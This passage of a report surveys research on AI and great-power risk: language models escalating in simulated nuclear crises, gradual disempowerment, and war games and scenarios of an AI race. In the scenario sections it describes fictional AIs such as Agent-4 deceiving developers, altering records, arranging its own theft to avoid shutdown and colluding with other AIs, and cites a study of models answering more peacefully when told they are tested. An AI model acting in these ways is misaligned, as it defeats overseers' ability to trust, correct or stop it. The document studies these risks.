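Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control any use of nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. AI could still shape a decision to use them by filtering what leaders see and suggesting what they might do. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that existing AI systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed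 up escalation.

A government might even deliberately take people out of the decision to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, suggest that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe if no frightened leader can call it off, but that also means nobody can call it off after a false alarm.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that armies will target the sensors and networks that feed each other's AI. An attack that blinded a nuclear power could set off an automatic response like the one the Soviet Union built into Dead Hand, its nuclear retaliation system.

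### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they overreact. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model each govern a nation for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations, ran each combination ten times, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

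Every model escalated at first, and none reliably de-escalated afterwards. Even when the game began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. It chose nuclear weapons in only 0.2 per cent of its actions, but it took so many actions that this came to about 1.2 nuclear strikes per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it," had the highest rate, at about 7 per cent.

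*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used stronger models and a longer crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

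| Model | Used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, however badly it was losing. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one.

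Payne's games also included accidents. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the player intended, and only that player learned that it was an accident. If the chance is 10 per cent, the chance of at least one accident in ten such moves is 65 per cent. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

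The rules of the game help explain the violence, though. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive its action was, and a side that gained enough territory won. Conceding was usually a bad move, so a model that escalated was partly just playing well.

Jensen and colleagues found much less violence when they asked models for advice on single decisions. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios with real countries in the leading role. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent, but was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

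The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked a model the same question about a crisis five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. This was partly because they shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that lets answers vary. But the advice a general gets about nuclear weapons shouldn't depend on the order of the options.

The wording of a prompt also affects how much models escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a game about who should govern Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, while a legal framing made them more restrained. The study counted harsh words and economic pressure as escalation, so the result has little bearing on war.

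### What such games reveal about real command

League and Dawson (2026) ran their own nuclear crisis game with AI players and concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows why the models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suspect the training data, because scholars of international relations write far more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Each explanation would need a different remedy, and neither study can separate these causes from the effect of the game's rules.

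A model may also behave differently if it knows it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 21, but it fell to 7 when an extra sentence told the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. Every model's score went down. A safety test could therefore make a model look more peaceful than it would be in use. An obvious war game might have the opposite effect, because a model could treat nuclear weapons as game pieces.

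Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game run with language models should influence policy or military plans without a safety case that others can audit. One reason is that a model may decide both what a country attempts and what happens as a result. In Rivera and colleagues' study, for example, a language model wrote the daily summary of events that all eight nations responded to, so a dramatic summary could make the next day more violent. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that even a model that reproduced human decisions would not capture how strange people can be.

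Real leaders also have advisers, allies and time. Payne notes that Kennedy's committee left 43 hours of recorded meetings from the Cuban missile crisis. Nobody proposes to give a language model the authority to launch nuclear weapons, so a model would influence decisions through the reports and options that reach such a committee. The games can't be used to estimate the probability of war, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. But the games do show that a deadline or a single sentence can change a model's advice, which is a serious fault in a system that people might consult when they have no time to check it.

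### Delegating until nobody steers

People could also lose control without a crisis. AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 online essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes one way this could happen. Companies buy software to advise their managers, then find it can do most of the managing. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they trade increasingly with one another and grow. They end up pursuing goals that have little to do with human welfare, but by then people depend on them too much to shut them down. No single AI rebels, and closing one company would achieve little because another would take its place.

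Dan Hendrycks made an evolutionary version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance, and differences in success. AI systems vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies keep those that perform best. If systems that hide their faults or gather influence are used more, those traits could spread even though nobody wanted them.

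Even mild competitive pressure could shift most production to firms that hand nearly all their decisions to AI. Suppose such firms produce a tenth of an industry's output, and their output grows by 10 per cent a year relative to everyone else's. They would produce half of the total after 23 years and 90 per cent after 46, even if no other firm changed its methods. In practice the shift would happen sooner, because the more cautious firms would copy the others.

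*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains why voters might be unable to stop this through politics. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work and companies that ran on AI paid the taxes, people could keep the right to vote and still lose much of the bargaining power behind it. Economic and political losses would also reinforce one another, since automated companies could use their wealth to press for laws that suited them.

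These arguments describe something that could happen but has not yet been observed, and they underestimate the influence of the people who choose which AI systems to use. Shareholders let managers make decisions without losing control, because they can dismiss the managers. Farmers bred cattle to be docile, and customers may likewise favour obedient AI. The evolutionary argument is strongest where buyers can't see the dangerous trait, or where an obedient system is noticeably slower.

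A government can also protect careful firms by holding all firms to the same rules, as it does when it limits lorry drivers' hours. It can't impose rules on its rivals abroad, so delegation would be hardest to stop in armies and in industries that a government thinks it needs to stay ahead.

### A story with several superhuman AIs

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a hypothetical race in which governments hand power to AI for fear of falling behind. In the scenario's 2027, three American companies are within a month of one another, and a Chinese company is about six months behind. The leading system, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research and secretly pursues its own goals. It expects its developers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, which allies with a misaligned Chinese system called Deep-2.

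The American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a trustworthy system from another company, test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human experts can't be certain which system to believe, but the government shuts Agent-4 down anyway.

Agent-4 then publishes its weights and offers its help to dozens of governments, telling them the United States will soon dominate them if they refuse. More than a dozen begin to use it, including Russia, India and Brazil. As the danger of war grows, many countries let it aim their drones and missiles.

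After Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate only a 10 per cent chance of taking over, so they offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave the Earth alone in return for three-quarters of outer space. Governments sign a public treaty to limit AI, and the three systems design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and their private bargain. It takes nearly a year to make enough special chips for Consensus-1. For the first few months, governments keep the peace by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

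A story like this isn't evidence that its events will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds the events a little too fast and too optimistic, and thinks that the United States might have won outright or that there might have been a world war. The story is useful mainly for thinking about the effects of having several AI developers. If three companies each had an independent 30 per cent chance of building an aligned system, there would be a 66 per cent chance that at least one succeeded and a 97 per cent chance that at least one failed. Competition would therefore raise the chances of both a trustworthy AI and a dangerous one.

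The outcome then depends on whether aligned or misaligned AI systems have the advantage. Aligned systems can gain human allies and more computing power, and they don't need to keep up a deception, but misaligned systems can break laws and cause harm without asking permission. If attacking is much easier than defending in some field, such as biological weapons, one misaligned system might do more damage than several aligned ones could prevent.

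### The case for a balance

Some authors think close rivals would make the world safer. Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, thinks the main danger lies in the years before AGI arrives, when no state knows what its rivals can do. The United States and the Soviet Union faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba during a similar period of uncertainty. With AGI, leaders could simulate how a rival would react to a blockade, or how sanctions would spread through an economy. If both sides tested their plans on systems built to common standards, they would expect similar consequences and misread each other less often. Kreps therefore wants development to be fast and open enough for other countries to follow it.

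This would require openness that racers have good reason to refuse, and Kreps accepts that a state could lose out if it reveals its progress while its rival hides. Similar forecasts would not guarantee calm either. In Payne's games, two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. If both sides used the same system, they would also share its mistakes.

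CSIS found some support for the view that AI need not make people more aggressive. In early 2023 it ran crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players had to respond to a nuclear-armed rival that was threatening their ally. Only one of the two groups had intelligence about how far the rival relied on AI. In the first round, the groups' responses did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Both favoured a mixture of diplomacy and other pressure, and the group without the intelligence tried harder to talk to the rival.

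The result is only mildly reassuring. With about 15 people in each group, the test would miss even a difference between 50 and 80 per cent more often than not. The rival also followed a script, and the players made their decisions without any AI. CSIS itself expects that not knowing a rival's algorithms would make escalation more likely once fighting began.

The African Futures and Innovation programme thinks that parity in AI is probably necessary before the United States and China will govern it together. It puts China about seven months behind the United States and calls this near parity. The programme also builds scenarios of the world up to 2050, but it bases its argument about parity on nuclear history. It points out that countries have used nuclear weapons in war only when a single country had them, and that the superpowers negotiated controls after both could destroy each other.

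The nuclear peace, however, depended on each side's ability to do the other terrible damage, not on parity. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended without war even though the United States had far more intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union. Being a close second in AI gives a country no such protection, because automated research could turn a lead of months into one of years. Near parity may still be a good time to negotiate, since each side can imagine losing.

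### Could a balance last?

Nuclear weapons would give a balance among AI powers some stability, because they make conquest very dangerous. But they can't protect anyone from a false alarm or stop a country from handing its institutions to machines. A long peace between rivals might even make that handover more likely, since decades of competition would give the most automated firms and ministries time to replace the rest.

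The number of powers also matters because a crisis can start between any two of them, and five powers form ten pairs. A larger group could unite against a member that tried to dominate, but any agreement among its members would be harder to police.

In the AI Futures Project's story, the balance doesn't last. The systems can't trust one another to keep a deal, because Elara-3 might soon become strong enough to ignore it, or its opponents might invent a decisive weapon, so enforcement goes to a single AI, Consensus-1. That replaces the balance with a single power, which eventually betrays many of the governments that accepted it. The story's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it upheld the interests of many nations, and couldn't make either work, but admits that this may have been a failure of imagination.

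A balance without such an enforcer would need progress slow enough that a small lead couldn't become a large one, inspections good enough to reveal a secret project, and defences that could cope with a hostile AI, whoever released it. Publicly available models make this harder, because a deal between Washington and Beijing doesn't bind everyone who can download them.

Rivals could reduce the danger of accidental war with more modest steps. The new channel for AI incidents between the United States and China could address the problem in Payne's games, where only one side knew that an escalation was a mistake. That side would have to convince the other, since an attacker could also claim that its strike was an accident. Governments could also agree on minimum delays before automated systems retaliate, or on targets that those systems must never attack, such as nuclear command networks. Each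 side would give up some speed, so neither is likely to do this alone. They would have to agree before a crisis, while neither thinks the other's machines are attacking.

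## What scenarios and war games have shown

Formal models leave out much of what governments and companies would face in a real race, such as elections, spies, bluffs and bad advice. To include these, some researchers run war games in which people act out a race, and others write detailed scenarios of one. With either method, the same starting point can lead to different endings.

### Intelligence Rising

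Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. A group of academics has been developing it since 2018, partly to teach players about the dangers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and three colleagues, draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

Usually two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Larger groups add another company, and a game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policies, such as a treaty or a blockade, and decides what its AI researchers will work on. Teams can keep their choices secret, and all of them commit before learning what the others have done. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling a die.

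The most advanced technology in the game is AGI, or a set of AI services that can do as much. When a team deploys it, a die roll determines whether it is safe. More than one team often reaches it on the final turn, and each must roll. A single unsafe system makes the ending bad for everyone. If three teams each had an 80 per cent chance of a safe system, all three would be safe only 51 per cent of the time. A few games ended earlier, when one side's advantage in hacking became decisive.

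Companies almost always raced when all research was public. In most games governments backed companies in the race, and in a large minority they competed directly, often after taking control of a company. Company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but those trying to reach AGI first put off their own safety research until the last turns or tried to get governments to pay for it.

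When a team was about to deploy AGI, the facilitator nearly always gave it the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever waited, even though many players were already worried about AI. Some groups agreed to pause before anyone reached AGI, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

The game's rules may explain some of this difference. Nothing happens after the last turn, so a team that waits can't catch up later or win customers by being careful. Real companies have a future to think about, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training new models. But neither delay meant giving up a final victory, so the game may still be a fair guide to the last step of a race.

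In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from deploying AGI. These attacks often began with hacking, because one side commonly led in cyber power while the other led in AI. China was especially likely to use force if two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. In about a third of the most recent games, it invaded Taiwan and seized the chip factories, which slowed American companies but didn't stop them. A few games included nuclear weapons. Fighting never improved the ending, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to deploy quickly.

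The attacks in these games support the argument that a laggard may fight if it expects to lose everything, but they probably overstate how often it would. Players know that AGI is coming because the rules include it. A real government would have to start a war based on a forecast, and Burdette and Demelash think few would do so.

Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to build AGI together. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Deals that teams made in the last turn usually failed too. Good endings nearly always required cooperation, and teams had the best chance when they started early, built trust over years and agreed on ways to check compliance. Agreements tended to fall apart when the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, though this depended on how players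 portrayed the new president.

The facilitators also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided a treaty protected the independence of Western states, because players in the Chinese role took safety at least as seriously as those in the American role. This is weak evidence about China, because the games mostly showed how Westerners imagine Chinese leaders. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

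### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's exercises begin with a crisis instead of playing through a whole race. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, usually playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, learn that it has changed, and discuss it again. RAND ran 52 sessions with nine scenarios in about a year, according to RAND researcher Rich Girven. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

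*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six sessions of the scenario closest to the race between states. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and wants the government's support.

Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that would help American companies but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

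This fits the models in which a bigger prize gives states more reason to race. But RAND did not randomly assign these beliefs to players. A player who already distrusted China might both expect the first country to win everything and favour a tough response, without one view causing the other.

Players also had no way to judge whether the company had built AGI, or whether China could do so in a year. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. Otherwise, a company could get public money by exaggerating what it had built, and a government could speed up a race in response to a programme that was going to fail.

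*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which players face a crisis without knowing whether an AI takeover or a war has begun. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading around the world.

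In all four sessions, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to shut down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They thought doing both would be very difficult. A government that wrongly blamed China during that first week could therefore confront the country whose help it needed most.

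Other RAND scenarios have little to do with a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) analyses 26 games about economic disruption.

### Hoover's crisis over Taiwan

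In autumn 2025 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, ran a war game about a crisis between the United States and China, which a participant describes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The players took the role of Chinese commanders and thought they were being cautious. A few days into the crisis, an AI-enabled system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some people on board. American ships then began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to announcing a formal alliance with Taiwan.

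Nobody in the game chose to start a war, yet the two countries came close to one. The malfunction was scripted, so the game can't show how likely such an accident is, but it does show how quickly a government could lose control of a crisis if its rival saw the accident as an attack. The Hoover Institution also held a public panel in October 2025, where experts on China and crisis simulation discussed how AI might make such a conflict less dangerous.

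### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models in February 2027 but stays behind. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. The company's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them, and a memo about this reaches the press. The Chinese project is only about two months behind when a committee of ten people from the company and the government must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

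| | The committee keeps going | The committee slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 6–4 | 6–4 |
| Agent-4 | Stays in use after quick fixes, and designs a successor that serves its own goals | Researchers isolate it, catch it lying and shut it down |
| Later American systems | Superintelligent by the end of 2027, and misaligned | Superintelligent in 2028, after a restart with models whose reasoning people can read |
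| China | The American and Chinese AIs design a shared successor, supposedly to keep the peace | China's AI, also misaligned, makes a secret deal with the American one and betrays its government |
| Outcome | In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | A small committee controls the most powerful AI in the world |

Only two votes separate these endings, but the slowdown also depends on two favourable assumptions. Researchers must be able to align a superintelligence within months once they pause to study the problem, and the government must be able to make up the lost time, which it does by giving OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals. If alignment took five years, the same vote would either give China time to overtake or lead OpenBrain to restart with the problem unsolved. The authors consider the slowdown's assumptions about alignment optimistic and recommend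 neither ending.

Larsen, Dean and colleagues don't regard the second ending as a happy one either. They write in *AI 2040* that *AI 2027* predicted either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. War comes close in both endings but never breaks out. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal paper, points out that *AI 2027* includes American plans for strikes on Chinese data centres, and argues that such plans become thinkable once officials believe AGI will be decisive.

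The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts later and then earlier again. Its November 2026 update returned to 2027, the year AI surpasses the best human researchers in the story. *AI 2040* is a plan rather than a forecast. In it, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, varies both the technology and people's decisions. Its five scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and whether one actor dominates, and each has two endings. In "Plateau", progress stalls by late 2026 and talk of an arms race fades because officials no longer expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage. Progress instead sped up in 2026, but the scenario is still a useful contrast with *AI 2027*, where the race ends only after somebody wins it.

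### Playing *AI 2027* as a game

The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop game based on its story. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, someone who played the misaligned AI describes 30-minute rounds in which AI improves at the pace predicted in the story. The other players represent people with influence over AI and pursue those people's goals.

Most of what is known about how the games ended comes from players' recollections. One player recalls a session in which a competent American government that feared AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In a second session, China was the competent and fearful government and everyone else behaved as expected. The AIs won easily, which the player attributed partly to China having much less leverage. In another session, all the AIs were misaligned, but they refused to build superintelligence because they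 doubted they could control it.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions in *AI 2027*, which earlier exercises helped to shape and which now sets the pace of the game. A session that ends as the story does therefore adds little independent support for either the story or the game. Sessions that end differently are more informative because they show which roles have enough power to change the outcome even at that pace.

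### Why the endings can't be counted as odds

In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed deploying AGI once it was ready. The games were far from a random sample of real decisions. Many players knew one another and shared similar views, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take AI risk very seriously. If they had been a random sample, the result would put the true chance of a delay below about 7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

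Players may also be bad at imagining people unlike themselves. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues found that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. RAND has more access to people who have held power, but analysts still made up 33 of the 50 participants in its Robot Insurgency sessions.

The designers' judgements affect the results too. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Those odds came from the moderator's view of the world, so an invasion in the game would be poor evidence that export controls lead to war. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI improve faster than they expected, to show players that its progress might surprise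 them. They later found that the faster pace was closer to what happened.

The record of the games is also limited. Facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. The paper's lessons come from three of the facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They mostly say that results happened "often" or "in quite a few games", without giving numbers. They acknowledge these limits and would like other teams to run similar games for comparison.

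RAND repeated its Two Moonshots scenario carefully, but only six times. Even if all six groups had chosen the same response, that would happen about 5 per cent of the time if each group had only a 61 per cent chance of choosing it. Girven says the exercises are meant for preparation, not prediction, and they are better suited to preparation. Officials can learn from a single session that they have no way to check a company's claim to have built AGI, which is useful to know even if such a crisis is rare.

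Games played by language models, like the one League and Dawson ran, are far easier to repeat, but nobody knows how closely the models resemble real leaders. A better test of cause and effect is to change only one thing between groups of human players. CSIS did this in its 2023 crisis games by assigning players at random. RAND could test its finding about first-mover advantage the same way, by telling half its groups that the first country to build AGI would stay ahead and the other half that rivals would catch up within a year.

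## What decides which ending comes about

War games, formal models and the history of earlier rivalries help to identify the conditions that push a race towards an AI takeover, dominance by the winner, war, or a contest that no one directs. War games can't give the odds of each ending, however. The table covers eight of these conditions. Most of the evidence comes from models and arguments, because nobody has seen a race like this finish.

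| Condition | Makes more likely | Makes less likely | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large lead | Dominance; an attack by the laggard | Takeover, if the leader spends the time on safety | Armstrong and colleagues' model; attacks by laggards in Intelligence Rising |
| Fast progress | Takeover; dominance; war, if rivals notice | A lasting balance | Katzke and Futerman's argument; signs of faster progress in 2026 |
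| Progress that rivals can see | An attack, if the laggard learns that it is losing | Shortcuts in a long contest; cheating on an agreement | *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*; Fudenberg and Koh's models |
| Hard alignment | Takeover | Dominance by people; racing, if governments know how hard it is | Divided expert opinion; Roussel and colleagues' model |
| Strong security against theft | Dominance; an attack by the laggard | Harm from stolen models; shortcuts by a leader afraid of losing its lead | Katzke and Futerman's argument; Soviet spying on the atomic bomb |
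| A high cost of war | Takeover or dominance, because the race continues | War | The Cold War; the bargaining example |
| Strong enmity | Takeover; war | Agreements | Models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Stafford and colleagues |
| More contestants | Takeover; accidental war; delegation that nobody can stop | Dominance by one contestant | Most of the formal models, with some exceptions |

The speed of AI improvement affects more of the endings than any other condition. Rapid improvement turns a small lead into a large one and leaves less time for safety work or talks. The AI Futures Project thinks its story about several superhuman AIs would unfold in much the same way if it began in 2030 or 2035, because it depends more on how quickly AI improves than on when AI reaches human level. A paper on international security published by OpenAI warns that governments have no institutions or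 experience to prepare them for "a century of military science occurring every decade".

Some dangers would remain even if progress were slow. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, even AI that stopped improving before it could automate its own research might produce weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. Mass unemployment could concentrate power among very few people, and persuasive AI systems could manipulate voters on a huge scale.

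Whether AI takes over depends on how hard alignment is, while war depends largely on what governments believe. Patell and Guest think officials may worry more about a decisive strategic advantage as AI improves, even if nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible. A country that is behind could therefore start a war to stop a leader that could never have dominated it.

The evidence is mixed on whether enmity leads people to accept catastrophic risks. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war. Officials who thought this way about AI might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of it to avoid falling behind. The slogan shows that people can hold such preferences, but the superpowers repeatedly stepped back from war when they had to choose.

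More contestants make a race more dangerous, even if most of them are careful. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse", in which developers disagree about whether a system is safe and the least cautious one goes ahead. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 14 per cent with three developers and 40 per cent with ten. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects had no realistic chance of building the most powerful systems, so the number of serious contenders is much smaller, but it would rise if strong models leaked or became cheap to build.

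### When reducing one danger increases another

In the simulation games reported in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, even strong safety efforts frequently failed because states that were behind started a war to stop a rival from making its power and values permanent. The leader's safety work did not reassure them about that. This counts against the argument, made by many people who want the United States to race, that a lead would buy time for safety.

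A small addition to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how these effects compete. With maximum enmity and public information, a leader that is ahead by Δ avoids an AI disaster with probability Δ, up to a lead of 1. Suppose that the chance of a preventive attack also grows with the lead and equals kΔ, where k is the chance of an attack when the lead is 1. The chance of avoiding both dangers is then

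Δ(1 − kΔ)

If k is 0.4, a longer lead is always better, and the chance of avoiding both war and an AI disaster rises to 60 per cent at a lead of 1. If k is 0.8, the chance peaks at about 31 per cent with a lead of about 0.6, then falls to 20 per cent at a lead of 1. The longest lead stops being the best once k exceeds 0.5. This simple model treats a war and an AI disaster as equally bad. Under it, anyone who wants the longest possible lead for safety must believe that such a lead would provoke an attack less than half the time. Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive war is unlikely supports that belief, while the results of Intelligence Rising count against it.

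Visibility can also either provoke an attack or help an agreement hold. A satellite photograph of a data centre, for example, could help a government choose a target or trust a treaty. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, laggards attack if AI progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide the state of its programme, because they can then see that they have one last chance to stop the leader. Katzke and Futerman want projects to be visible so that each side can check that the other is keeping an agreement.

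The effect of inspections depends largely on timing. Inspections that begin while rivals are nearly level mostly reassure both sides, because each sees that the other is not about to win. If they begin when one side is far ahead, the laggard may learn that it is about to lose. This is a strong reason to set up inspections before anyone knows who will be ahead.

Secrecy is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree about who is stronger. Both might then enter a war expecting to win. A government could also go into a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers.

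Protecting AI from theft creates a similar problem, which Katzke and Futerman call a dilemma. If spies can steal the leader's work, its rivals keep pace using research the leader paid for. Preventing theft takes away a peaceful way for rivals to keep up, which gives them more reason to attack.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe the same difficulty with deterrence by sabotage. It works only if great powers can get past security that still keeps criminals out. They add that each theft of AI technology increases the number of groups able to do advanced AI research, which would make it harder to agree on a pause.

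A leader could partly avoid this dilemma by protecting its most dangerous work while sharing some of the benefits. A laggard that can't steal the leader's work could still buy access to its models, or receive older discoveries in return for staying out of the race, as Stafford and Trager proposed. Stealing a model may also do little to calm a laggard that lacks the computing power to run it at scale. But sharing would reduce the leader's chance of dominating everyone else, so a government that wanted dominance would be unlikely to agree.

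If alignment succeeded and governments were confident that they could control superintelligence, a takeover would be less likely, but dominance by the winner would be more realistic. The leader would then have less reason to slow down, and the laggard would have more reason to fear losing. If alignment is hard and every government knows it, racing makes little sense. Barnett and Scher assume that it would be similarly bad for China or the United States to build superintelligence first, because the system would probably be misaligned either way. The situation is most dangerous if alignment is hard but governments believe it is easy.

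Rendall and colleagues report that, in a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A majority thought the chance was lower, so a government could find experts to support either view.

The more destructive a war would be, the less likely countries are to attack, but this also protects a country that is racing recklessly. Nuclear weapons deter a country from bombing its rival's data centres even if the rival is about to lose control of its AI. Reducing enmity involves less of this trade-off, because it weakens the reasons both to cut corners and to attack. But it is hard to do while rivals doubt each other's promises.

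### Putting the dangers together

The effects can be put into numbers, although the ones here are invented. Suppose that a race brings war with a probability of 0.2. If there is no war, the chance of an AI takeover is 0.3. If there is neither, the chance that one contestant dominates the rest is 0.6. Otherwise nobody wins. The probabilities are

- war: 0.20
- takeover: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- dominance: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.34
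- no winner: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.22

The table shows what happens if some of these numbers change.

| Change | War | Takeover | Dominance | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Chance of war halved | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Chance of war halved, but chance of takeover without war rises to 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| All three chances halved | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

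Halving the chance of war makes all the other endings more likely, because more races continue long enough to reach them. The combined chance of war or takeover still falls, from 0.44 to 0.37. But if dominance by any winner also counts as a disaster, the total falls only from 0.78 to 0.75, because most of the races that avoid war end in takeover or dominance instead.

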